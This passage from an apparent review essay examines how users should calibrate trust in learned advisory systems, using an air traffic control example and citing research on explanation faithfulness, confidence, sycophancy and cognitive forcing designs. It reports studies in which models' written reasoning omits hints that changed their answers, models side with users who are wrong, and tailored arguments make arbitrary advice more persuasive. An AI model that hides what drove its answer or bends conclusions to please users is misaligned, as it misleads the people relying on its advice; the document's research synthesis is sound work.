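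Developers also replace the model itself. Suppose the controller has seen 200 sound recommendations in a row. If they were a fair sample of her traffic, she can be 95% confident that the aid's error rate is below about 1.5%. After only 20 sound recommendations from a new version, the 95% limit is about 14%. The old record may still be some evidence about the new version, because successive versions often resemble one another, but she cannot tell how much by watching the old version.

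A new version of the aid can leave her worse off even if it is more accurate. Suppose the old version was wrong in 100 of every 1,000 conflicts, and every error involved a climbing aircraft. She learned to check those recommendations and corrected 80 of the errors, so 20 got through. The new version is wrong in only 50 of every 1,000 conflicts, but 40 of them involve level aircraft. If she still checks only the climbs, she corrects 8 of the other 10 errors and lets 42 through, more than twice as many as before.

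Conventional software changes too, but its designers can usually list the rules they altered and work out which conflicts those rules affect. After retraining a model, a developer can report how the new version did on a set of tests. Those results apply to the controller's own traffic only as far as the tests resemble it.

### A readable account and a true one

If a track record carries over poorly, an explanation of the aid's method should help, provided it is true, because it could show which new cases the record covers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. It is plausible if it makes sense to the reader, useful if it helps her do what she is trying to do, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output.

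A controller can tell from reading an explanation whether it is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to how the aid reached its recommendation. Suppose a learned aid recommends slowing aircraft A and explains that this keeps both aircraft on their planned routes. The statement is true, and she can check it. But the aid may have recommended slowing A because the controllers in its training data usually slowed the aircraft on the left. The explanation would still help her evaluate this manoeuvre, but it would not help her judge the aid's advice in the next conflict, where slowing the aircraft on the left may be wrong.

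#### Whether the written steps mention what changed the answer

Young tested faithfulness by checking whether a model's written steps mentioned a hint that had changed its answer. The share that did ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, the share across all models was 53.9%. Young cites an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues (2025) that used the same six kinds of hint and found lower shares, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

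Most users would see even less than these figures suggest, because they read only the answer and not the steps before it. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the preliminary steps acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the influence and suppress it, but the count does not establish that, since an answer is much shorter than the steps and leaves most of them out. Either way, the answer usually omits something that changed the advice.

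The exact percentages depend partly on how the cases are classified. In separate work, Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods, and the resulting rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, some of the methods agreed little more than they would have by chance. A gap of a few points between two models therefore means little, and part of the difference from Chen and colleagues' figures may come from the scoring. The hints were also artificial, so although the results show that the written steps can omit a decisive influence, they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

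#### Whether readers can follow the steps

Even when an explanation includes every step, a reader may misunderstand how the steps depend on one another. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed one sentence at a time from the steps that two models had written for simple arithmetic problems, then had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted it as depending on the removed one. They then asked 80 people to pick which of four earlier sentences a later sentence depended on.

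In one problem, a man runs several sprints of 60 metres, and the later sentence gives the length of a sprint. Removing the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, made no difference to the later sentence, but removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did. Most readers would expect the later sentence to depend on the restatement.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a technical background nor more time on a question helped. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, their shared choice was right 40% of the time. Participants did better with DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than with Qwen-3 (20.9%), so some models' steps may be easier to follow than others'.

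This test was harder than the task most users face. Removing a filler phrase can change what the next sentence is about without changing the final answer, and a user mainly wants to know which facts the answer depended on. The result still shows that people cannot reconstruct how a model produced its text by reading the text as they would a person's working.

#### Whether explanations help people predict the model

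Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion by asking what an explanation allows an observer to predict. A model first answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. An observer then predicted how the model would answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

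gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 77.5% with it, the gain is 0.075 / 0.30, or 25%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, even when the other models were stronger, so a model's own explanations seem to contain some information about it that an outsider could not work out from its answer.

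Some of the explanations did harm. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% led all five observers to the wrong prediction, and the researchers called these highly misleading. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue again.

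The observers in this study were language models, and people may gain much less from explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test in which 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. When language models did the predicting, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a strong model and 30 for a weak one.

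Participants' written comments help explain why they gained so little. They did well when the explanation stated a rule that also settled the new question, but had no basis for a prediction when the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned. Occasionally a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. This was a small study of an older model, but it gives some reason to doubt that people benefit as much as Mayne and colleagues' observers did.

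A user cannot assume that a more capable model explains itself more faithfully either. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text to change their own answer, then checked whether the answer changed. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found that results improved with size within two model families, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, but found no clear trend among commercial models. Young found that a model's family and training predicted faithfulness better than its size. These findings do not strictly contradict one another, because the three studies measured different things.

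### The gap between a model's confidence and the user's

A user who cannot follow the aid's method could still rely on it sensibly if she knew how likely each recommendation was to be right. A language model assigns a probability to each answer it might give, and that probability is some indication of whether the answer is correct, but the user normally sees only the text.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches people. In their first experiment, 122 people read a model's answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers took every pair of one right and one wrong answer and calculated how often the right one had received the higher estimate. Guessing would give a score of 0.5, and perfect discrimination would give 1. They calculated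 the same score from the model's internal probabilities.

| Model and type of question | Model's own probabilities | Participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Participants could thus barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities separated them fairly well. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so participants who expected the models' usual accuracy would have been too optimistic. The choice of questions would not explain why participants had such trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

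A second experiment with 179 people varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted answers less when the text began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure", so they understood the cue. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra length did not help them recognise correct answers. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) similarly reports that advice in every rhetorical style tested raised users' confidence, including the styles that did not make users more accurate.

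Steyvers and colleagues then examined only the responses whose wording matched the model's probability, with "I am not sure" on low-probability answers and "I am sure" on high-probability ones. For these responses, participants estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers' university, UC Irvine (2025), announced that developers could train models to give such explanations. The result is encouraging, but the experiment did not test such training, because the researchers wrote the instructions that produced each wording and selected the matching cases afterwards.

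When the wording matched the model's probability, participants made better estimates, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer when they had reason to doubt the model's. A controller who has reason to doubt the advice to slow A is in a stronger position, because she already has a plan to turn B.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) points out that a model's confidence can match its average accuracy without showing which answers are wrong. For example, if an aid is right in 80% of conflicts and gives every recommendation 80% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the controller decide which recommendations to reject. She needs confidence that is higher for right recommendations than for wrong ones, which is close to what Lee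 and See call resolution.

### Keeping trust specific

A defender of Lee and See's framework could reply that it already allows for this. Lee and See wanted trust to be specific to a function and a moment, so a controller should never have trusted "the aid" in general. On this view, she should still ask about its performance (what this version has done with this type of conflict inside this software), its process (what evidence there is about how it works) and its purpose (what its developers built it to do). But she should not carry the answers over from one case to another.

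The reply is correct but incomplete. A controller who followed it would not infer from aid Y's success with three aircraft that aid Y could handle a climb, and would treat an update as the start of a new track record. A control centre that followed it would ask the developer for notice of every change, and for test results for each type of conflict rather than one overall figure.

Specific trust needs much more evidence, however. If the controller divides her 200 sound recommendations equally among four types of conflict and two software settings, she has 25 of each. For any one combination, she can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 11%, compared with 1.5% for the undivided record. She also has to decide how to divide the record. She might separate climbing aircraft from level ones because that distinction matters to her, when the model's errors depend on some other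 feature of the traffic that she hasn't noticed. Any sensible list of tasks, for example, would have put the two football puzzles under the same heading.

A controller who understands a written algorithm can work out what it will do in a conflict she has never seen. With a learned system, she has to test the explanation before she can rely on it. Suppose the system recommends slowing aircraft A and explains that turning aircraft B would bring it too close to a third aircraft. She could remove the third aircraft in a simulator and run the conflict again. If the system still recommends slowing A, the third aircraft was not what determined the recommendation. If it now recommends turning B, the explanation has passed one test. After it passed many such tests, she would have good reason to believe the system's explanations in conflicts of that kind. But that belief would rest on a track record,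 and it would be no more reliable than any other track record if the traffic or the software changed.

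## Agreement and purpose in systems trained on human approval

Purpose looks like the easiest of Lee and See's three grounds for a controller to learn about, since the developer can tell her what the aid is for. Lee and See could treat automation as embodying its designers' intentions because designers wrote the rules it followed.

The developers of a learned system cannot write their intentions into it this way. They choose something they can measure, such as users' ratings, and train the system to score well on it. The measure is a proxy for what they want, and where the two differ, the system's behaviour tends to follow the proxy. The controller can therefore learn from a statement of purpose what the developers hoped for, but not what training rewarded. The aid may still behave in ways nobody intended, even when she uses it correctly.

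A control centre that wants an aid to recommend the best solution might train it on records of which recommendations controllers accepted. Controllers at Shannon accepted their own earlier solutions more often than their colleagues', although all the solutions were safe. Training on such records would reward the aid for repeating each controller's habits, so controllers would accept its recommendations more often without the solutions getting any better.

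### How approval can reward agreement

Developers of language models commonly ask people which of two responses they prefer, then train the model to produce the kind of response people choose. This can lead to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right.

Training on human approval can favour wrong answers even when raters do not prefer falsehoods. Suppose raters compare an accurate answer that contradicts them with a wrong answer that agrees with them. They choose the accurate answer whenever they spot the error, and otherwise choose the agreeable one three times out of four. If they spot the error 40% of the time, they choose the accurate answer in 55% of comparisons. If they spot it only 30% of the time, that falls to 47.5%, and training starts to favour the wrong answer. Approval is therefore least reliable as a proxy for accuracy on questions that people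 cannot check, which are often the ones they most need advice about.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) summarises early evidence from Sharma and colleagues (2023) that people's preference ratings could favour responses that agreed with the user even when those responses were no more truthful. Models also changed correct answers when users challenged them, and praised a piece of work more when the user claimed to have written it.

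Training on human approval is probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, suggest that a model may also treat a request for help with an idea as a request to confirm it, or continue a conversation to fit what the user has already said. If so, models might still be sycophantic even if developers stopped training them on ratings.

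Sycophancy also covers several behaviours. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) distinguishes informational sycophancy, which is agreement with false claims, from cognitive and affective sycophancy, which concern the user's reasoning and emotions. An aid can address a controller warmly and still recommend a manoeuvre she would not have chosen, so a friendly tone does not by itself make the advice less accurate.

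### Sycophancy in models from 2025 and 2026

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

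The first figure depends on how the researchers counted, because they left out responses that took no explicit stance. A typical model took an explicit stance on only about 885 of the 3,027 general advice questions. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report the same pattern under other ways of counting and date the tests to between March and August 2025.

Naveed and Fain tested a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, with no added instructions and with three sets of instructions: to put accuracy ahead of agreement, to be mildly agreeable, and to be strongly agreeable.

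| | Accuracy first | No added instructions | Mildly agreeable | Strongly agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the user's framing | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Told both sides of a dispute they were not at fault | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Right after repeated challenges from a user | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Right on neutral questions | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |

The last two rows come from different sets of questions, so results can only be compared across each row. The instructions hardly affected how well the model answered neutral questions, but they greatly affected whether it kept its answers when presented with an opposing argument. This is another problem with basing trust on purpose, because whoever deploys the model can change its behaviour with instructions the user never sees.

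In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested 54 models from eight companies with 60 standard messages and found no clear upward trend in sycophancy over time.

### What the aid's agreement is worth

In the earlier example, the controller is right 70% of the time and the aid is right 85% of the time, with independent errors. In a variation of that example, the aid repeats her answer in half of all cases, chosen at random, and judges independently in the rest.

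In half of the cases, the system repeats the user's answer, so they always agree, and she is right 70% of the time. This gives 50 percentage points of agreement, of which 35 are right. In the other half, the system judges independently, and they are both right 59.5% of the time and both wrong 4.5% of the time. This adds 32 points of agreement, of which 29.75 are right. In total, they agree in 82% of cases and are both right in 64.75%, so an answer they share is right 64.75/82 = 79% of the time.

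Disagreements can arise only in the independent half, so they fall from 36% of all cases to 18%. The aid disagrees and is right in 12.75% of all cases, so it is still right in 12.75/18 = 71% of disagreements.

| | Independent aid | Aid that copies half the time |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | 64% | 82% |
| They are right when they agree | 93% | 79% |
| They disagree | 36% | 18% |
| The aid is right when they disagree | 71% | 71% |
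| The aid is right overall | 85% | 77.5% |

A controller who reviewed only her disagreements with the aid would not discover the copying, because the aid is right as often as before in those cases. The copying increases how often they agree on a wrong answer, from 45 to about 173 times in 1,000 decisions. If she still gives a shared answer a 93% chance of being right, she has little reason to look for these errors. If she judges the aid by how often it agrees with her, as people without feedback tend to do, her estimate of its accuracy will rise from 64% to 82% while its true accuracy falls.

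The 71% holds only because the copying is unrelated to who is right. With an independent aid, 1,000 decisions would produce 255 disagreements in which the aid is right and 105 in which she is. Suppose the aid adopts her answer when she sounds confident, and she is most confident about a habitual mistake. If it does so in 155 of the 255 cases and 25 of the 105, 180 disagreements again remain, but the aid is right in only 56% of them.

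Giving way can also improve the advice. If the controller's objections usually contain information the aid lacked, the aid might give way in 80 of the 105 cases where she is right and only 20 of the 255 where she is wrong. It would then be right 91% of the time overall. Such changes are not sycophantic, even though they end in agreement, because the aid is responding to evidence.

### Effects on confidence, learning and trust

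Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being someone the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds.

Participants who received approval rated themselves more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live conversations. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

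Participants also trusted the model more when it approved of them. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments and in the live conversations, they rated the approving model 6% to 8% higher on capability and reliability and 6% to 9% higher on integrity, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Some described it as objective or fair.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of sycophancy alone because the experiments had no neutral condition. In the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues instructed the other model to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so some of the gap may come from people resisting criticism. Nobody independently judged who was right in the participants' own conflicts, so those who became surer that they were right were not necessarily mistaken. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addresses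 the first problem by comparing a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presents several perspectives without taking a side. Two of its studies also include an AI that challenges the user.

In one experiment, participants who were told that a person had written an approving reply trusted it more than those who thought it came from an AI system, but the approval affected both groups' judgements to a similar degree. A user who is sceptical of an AI system may still be influenced by its agreement.

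#### Learning from examples that fit the user's idea

Sycophancy can mislead without flattery or false statements. Batista and Griffiths describe a user who forms a hypothesis, h*, and tells a chatbot about it. A sycophantic chatbot supplies examples that fit her hypothesis, p(d | h*), rather than unbiased examples from the true process, p(d | true process). If she assumes the examples are unbiased, each one makes her more confident but brings her no closer to the truth.

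They tested this with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants had to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a natural first guess is "even numbers that go up by two".

Suppose the game uses only the even numbers up to 20. There are 1,000 possible sequences of three, and only eight go up by two each time. A random example is 125 times as likely to be 8-10-12 under the participant's guess as under the true rule, so if she sees that sequence and thinks it is random, her confidence should jump. But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because it fitted her guess, it would have shown her such a sequence under either rule, so her confidence should not change.

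In the experiment, 557 people each saw three sequences and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Researchers gave GPT-5.1 different instructions for choosing the second and third sequences.

| Sequences | Discovered the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
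| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to validate their thinking enthusiastically, and 11.8% of them found the rule. The enthusiasm therefore did no obvious harm beyond that of the default model. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the tone, which suggests that a developer could remove the compliments without fixing the main problem.

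The large gap between random sequences and the model's default behaviour came from an exploratory analysis, and more participants dropped out of the random group before giving a final rating. Examples that fitted a guess and examples that contradicted it did not differ significantly in their effect on discovery, although they did in their effect on confidence. The puzzle is abstract, and participants had no strong beliefs about it beforehand.

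Much the same can happen with advice. A controller might ask an aid whether turning B behind A is a good plan, and the aid might list three earlier conflicts in which that manoeuvre worked. Even if all three examples are genuine, she learns little from them about the conflicts in which the manoeuvre failed.

Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied political opinions. Batista and Griffiths report that brief conversations with sycophantic AI made participants' attitudes more extreme and certain, and that participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. Conlon and Schwardmann add that standard models had no such effect on attitudes in that study, and that only models explicitly instructed to flatter or challenge sometimes did.

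### Evidence that sycophantic advice can still change minds

Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including dividing an investment portfolio, forecasting share prices and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then either chatted with an AI model or went straight to the decision. The model was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning.

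This advice narrowed the gap between people leaning one way and those leaning the other by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with people who had no chat. The gap would have widened if the advice had simply reinforced people's views, and 82.3% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that it would widen. On tasks with a correct answer, chatting also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

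Sycophancy still had a cost. When the researchers made the model more sycophantic, the narrowing shrank, though the gap did not become wider than it was without a chat. The likely explanation is that even biased advice contained considerations participants had missed. An aid that leans towards the controller's plan may still mention the third aircraft, and this could be enough to change her mind. (In the copying example, by contrast, the aid adds no information at all in the cases where it copies.)

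Participants also found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer approval, but Naveed and Fain's results help reconcile these findings. They had 200 people talk with GPT-5.4-mini, under one of their four sets of instructions, about policy questions such as whether a four-day week should become standard. On five-point scales, participants rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. They rated the two agreeable versions no higher than the default.

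Together, these results suggest that users penalise an adviser for contradicting them more than they reward extra agreement. A developer training only on approval might therefore have no reason to make current models more sycophantic, but would have little reason to make them less so.

The penalty may reflect dislike of the model's manner rather than its disagreement, because the accuracy-first instructions also told it to skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short. Conlon and Schwardmann describe a study by Sun and Wang that separated agreement from flattery and found that agreement without flattery increased trust. People can also welcome a challenge. Participants in Park and colleagues' study chose an advisor that used their own values to argue for the opposite decision.

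Ratings were a poor guide to the accuracy-first version's effects. Participants changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. But their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% with the default. Whether that was an improvement depends on how justified their confidence had been, which cannot be determined for a policy question. In a second study with 198 people, all four versions gave feedback on emails, and the final drafts were about equally good.

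### Adapting the delivery and adapting the conclusion

An adviser can adapt its tone or arguments to the user without changing what it recommends. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested both kinds of adaptation. They asked 240 people with investing experience to rank three drug companies' shares, discuss them with GPT-5.4, and rank them again. The data supported several reasonable rankings. The researchers rotated the ranking that the model argued for through all six possible orders, regardless of the participant's own ranking.

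For half the participants, the model adapted its style to their personality, such as by changing the length of its replies and how much it hedged. For half the participants, selected independently of the first group, it connected its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their job, age or household. Everyone received the same evidence about the companies.

Connecting the arguments to participants' lives raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. It also raised the average movement towards the model's ranking from 37% to about 56% of the average initial gap. Adapting the style raised the share who changed their ranking from 40.8% to 53.3%, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and style did not reliably move people towards the model's ranking.

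Neither change detectably affected how correct or trustworthy participants thought the model was, though they reported feeling more influenced when it used facts about their lives. A developer who monitored only trust ratings would have missed a large effect on decisions.

The model's ranking was effectively random, so the personal arguments gave participants no better reason to accept it. Mentioning somebody's job can make advice more relevant, but here it made arbitrary advice more persuasive. An aid that framed every recommendation around a controller's dislike of monitoring could likewise make both good and bad advice more persuasive.

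An aid that changes only its tone or arguments to suit the controller still reaches its answer independently, so its agreement is worth as much as before and it can still correct her. However, its tailored arguments may persuade her when it is wrong. An aid that changes its answer to suit her makes errors that are more correlated with hers, as in the copying example, and may fail to warn her when she is wrong.

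### When fitting the conclusion to the user is legitimate

Some conclusions should depend on the user. An adviser recommending a restaurant would give worse advice if it ignored the user's dislike of fish. Batista and Griffiths make a similar point about creative work, where going along with the user's ideas is often correct. In both cases, the user's preferences are part of what makes an answer good, whereas they have no bearing on whether two aircraft will collide.

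Matching the recommendation to the user's preference can also be harmless when several solutions are equally good. If turning B and slowing A are equally safe and efficient, the aid can recommend the one the controller prefers without making the outcome worse, and she may carry it out faster and supervise it better. Westin's warning that users can accept a conformal aid regardless of its performance still applies, because she may come to trust the aid based on choices that didn't test how well it performs.

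Someone seeking a second opinion may want an independent answer even on a matter of taste. If a controller asks an aid which of two safe manoeuvres a colleague would choose, she learns nothing when it returns her own choice. The aid would be more useful if it reported that both are safe and that it used her usual preference to decide between them.

Resolving most air traffic conflicts involves both fact and preference. An aid could first work out which manoeuvres are safe, without using the controller's opinion, and then use her preferences to choose among them. If a third aircraft made turning aircraft B unsafe, the aid would exclude that option however often she had chosen it before. Training on acceptance alone does not keep safety separate from preference, because the record is the same whether she accepted a turn that suited her or accepted an unsafe one without noticing the danger.

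## Methods for calibrating reliance on differing advice

Even an aid that keeps safety separate from the controller's preferences will sometimes be wrong, and she will sometimes reject correct advice. Designers have tried to reduce both errors by changing when the advice appears, what comes with it, and whether the aid proposes a plan or checks hers. They can also adapt the advice to her, teach her the aid's method, or test the aid before she uses it.

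### Answering before the advice appears

A controller could record her own plan, such as turning B behind A, before the aid shows its recommendation. This is mainly meant to reduce over-reliance, because someone who sees the advice first may never form an answer to compare with it. It also keeps her answer independent of the aid's. In the earlier example, an answer that she and the aid reached separately was right 93% of the time, but their agreement is much weaker evidence if she read the aid's answer first.

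Recording an answer first is a cognitive forcing function, an interruption at the moment of decision that makes people think before accepting an easy answer. Medicine uses others, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three cognitive forcing functions with 199 people recruited online. Participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from photographs of meals and chose a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar taste. A simulated aid identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

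In the first design, participants answered alone and could then revise. In the second, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button, and in the third they waited 30 seconds for it. The researchers compared these designs with advice and explanations that appeared immediately. The figures below are for picking the ingredient to remove.

| | No aid | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
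| Right when the aid was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the aid when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but when the aid was wrong, participants who used them still did far worse than people with no aid. They were also no more accurate overall than participants who saw the advice immediately, seemingly because they made less use of good advice too. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that when the aid was right, about 72% of participants chose correctly with immediate advice and about 67% with forcing.

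Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the aid is wrong. If forcing had the same effects with an aid that was right 95% of the time, it would lower overall accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that recording an answer first works better than a delay. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice. The benefit also varied with how much people enjoy demanding thinking. When the aid was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2% to 11% among participants who enjoy such thinking more. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant.

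Asking people for a provisional decision before showing them an AI system's findings may add little time when they have to study the case anyway. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato (2022) reports that doing this did not make a radiology task take longer. A controller with 15 seconds to respond has less time for an extra step.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing functions made automation bias worse. In the exercise experiment described earlier, participants who chose before reading why the aid disagreed followed its wrong advice as often as the others, so committing to an answer first does not ensure that people will reject wrong advice.

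### Questions about the advice

A designer can also show the advice and then ask the user to examine it. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of question for reviewing AI-written plans, which are closer to advice about a method. They asked 214 people to review plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a mistake: a missing step, a wrong step or irrelevant steps. One group identified the assumptions behind the plan's steps. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did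 neither.

Participants who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed plans than those who considered what might change (p = .008). But neither group differed significantly from the group that answered no questions, so the results do not show that either kind of question is better than none.

A second analysis, which allowed for differences between participants and tasks, appears to contradict the first. In it, the assumptions group's odds of a correct assessment were less than half those of the group without questions (odds ratio 0.45, p = .002). However, this analysis also reverses the order of all four groups and makes the flawed plans look easier to judge than the sound ones, although participants had judged the flawed plans less accurately. This may be because the statistical model predicted mistakes instead of correct assessments. If so, looking for assumptions did help, but the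 result is uncertain until somebody checks.

Asking about assumptions seems to suit air traffic control better than asking what-if questions. "What speed does this advice assume for A?" gives the controller something to check against the radar, while "What if A slows down late?" requires her to work through another conflict. Some of Ghosh and colleagues' interviewees found the what-if questions tiring or disruptive. But somebody has to list the assumptions. GPT-4o wrote them in the experiment, and an aid that lists its own could leave out the one that is false.

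### Responding to the user's trust

The methods so far treat every user alike, but a delay that restrains a trusting controller may only annoy a sceptical one. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested aids that adapt to the user's current trust in them. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed fictional patients. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the aid's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 10.

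Without any adjustment, doctors accepted 26% of the aid's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

When trust was below 5, the adaptive aid gave reasons supporting its answer. This made under-reliance 13–31% lower than with an unchanging aid, and final decisions were 10–19% more accurate. When trust was above 8, the aid gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. Over-reliance then fell by 10–23%, and accuracy rose by 8–20%. Giving either kind of explanation all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

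Making participants wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but showing the message "AI is thinking" for 10 seconds before the advice did not reduce under-reliance when trust was low. The supporting explanations also came with a 15-second wait, so the extra time may explain part of their benefit.

Srinivasan and Thomason then repeated the comparison with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 60 people answering science questions. Adapting the explanations reduced under-reliance when trust was low from 65.1% to 44.4%, and over-reliance when it was high from 56.4% to 42.4%.

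These comparisons may be biased even though the researchers assigned people to an aid at random. Each aid influenced how trust developed, so the moments of low trust under one aid may differ from those under another. If good reasons quickly restored most people's trust, for example, those who still reported low trust would be the most sceptical.

The thresholds also ignore whether the trust is justified. If the aid solves 98% of conflicts like this one, a controller may be right to rate her trust at 9 out of 10, and giving her reasons to doubt the aid could lead her to reject good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with the aid's actual capability.

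The practical obstacle is measuring trust. Controllers cannot rate an aid after every conflict, and they often never learn which solution was better. The researchers tried to estimate trust from earlier results, but their best estimate correlated only 0.51 with reported trust, and none of the methods reliably detected very high or very low trust. Giving sceptics only the case for the aid's answer also raises a question of candour. An aid should disclose any known weakness in its answer, however much or little the user trusts it.

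### Proposing a plan or criticising the user's

An aid could wait for the controller to plan B's turn and alert her only if it detected a problem, instead of recommending that she slow A. She would then always form her own plan.

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied 30 airline pilots who rerouted flights around bad weather. One version of their planning software let pilots sketch a route and calculated its consequences. Another could also find a route within limits the pilot set, and a third proposed a route automatically. In one scenario, the automatic proposal was a risky route between two storm areas, because the software did not allow for uncertainty in the forecast. Pilots who received that proposal were more likely to choose the route than those who had to sketch their own.

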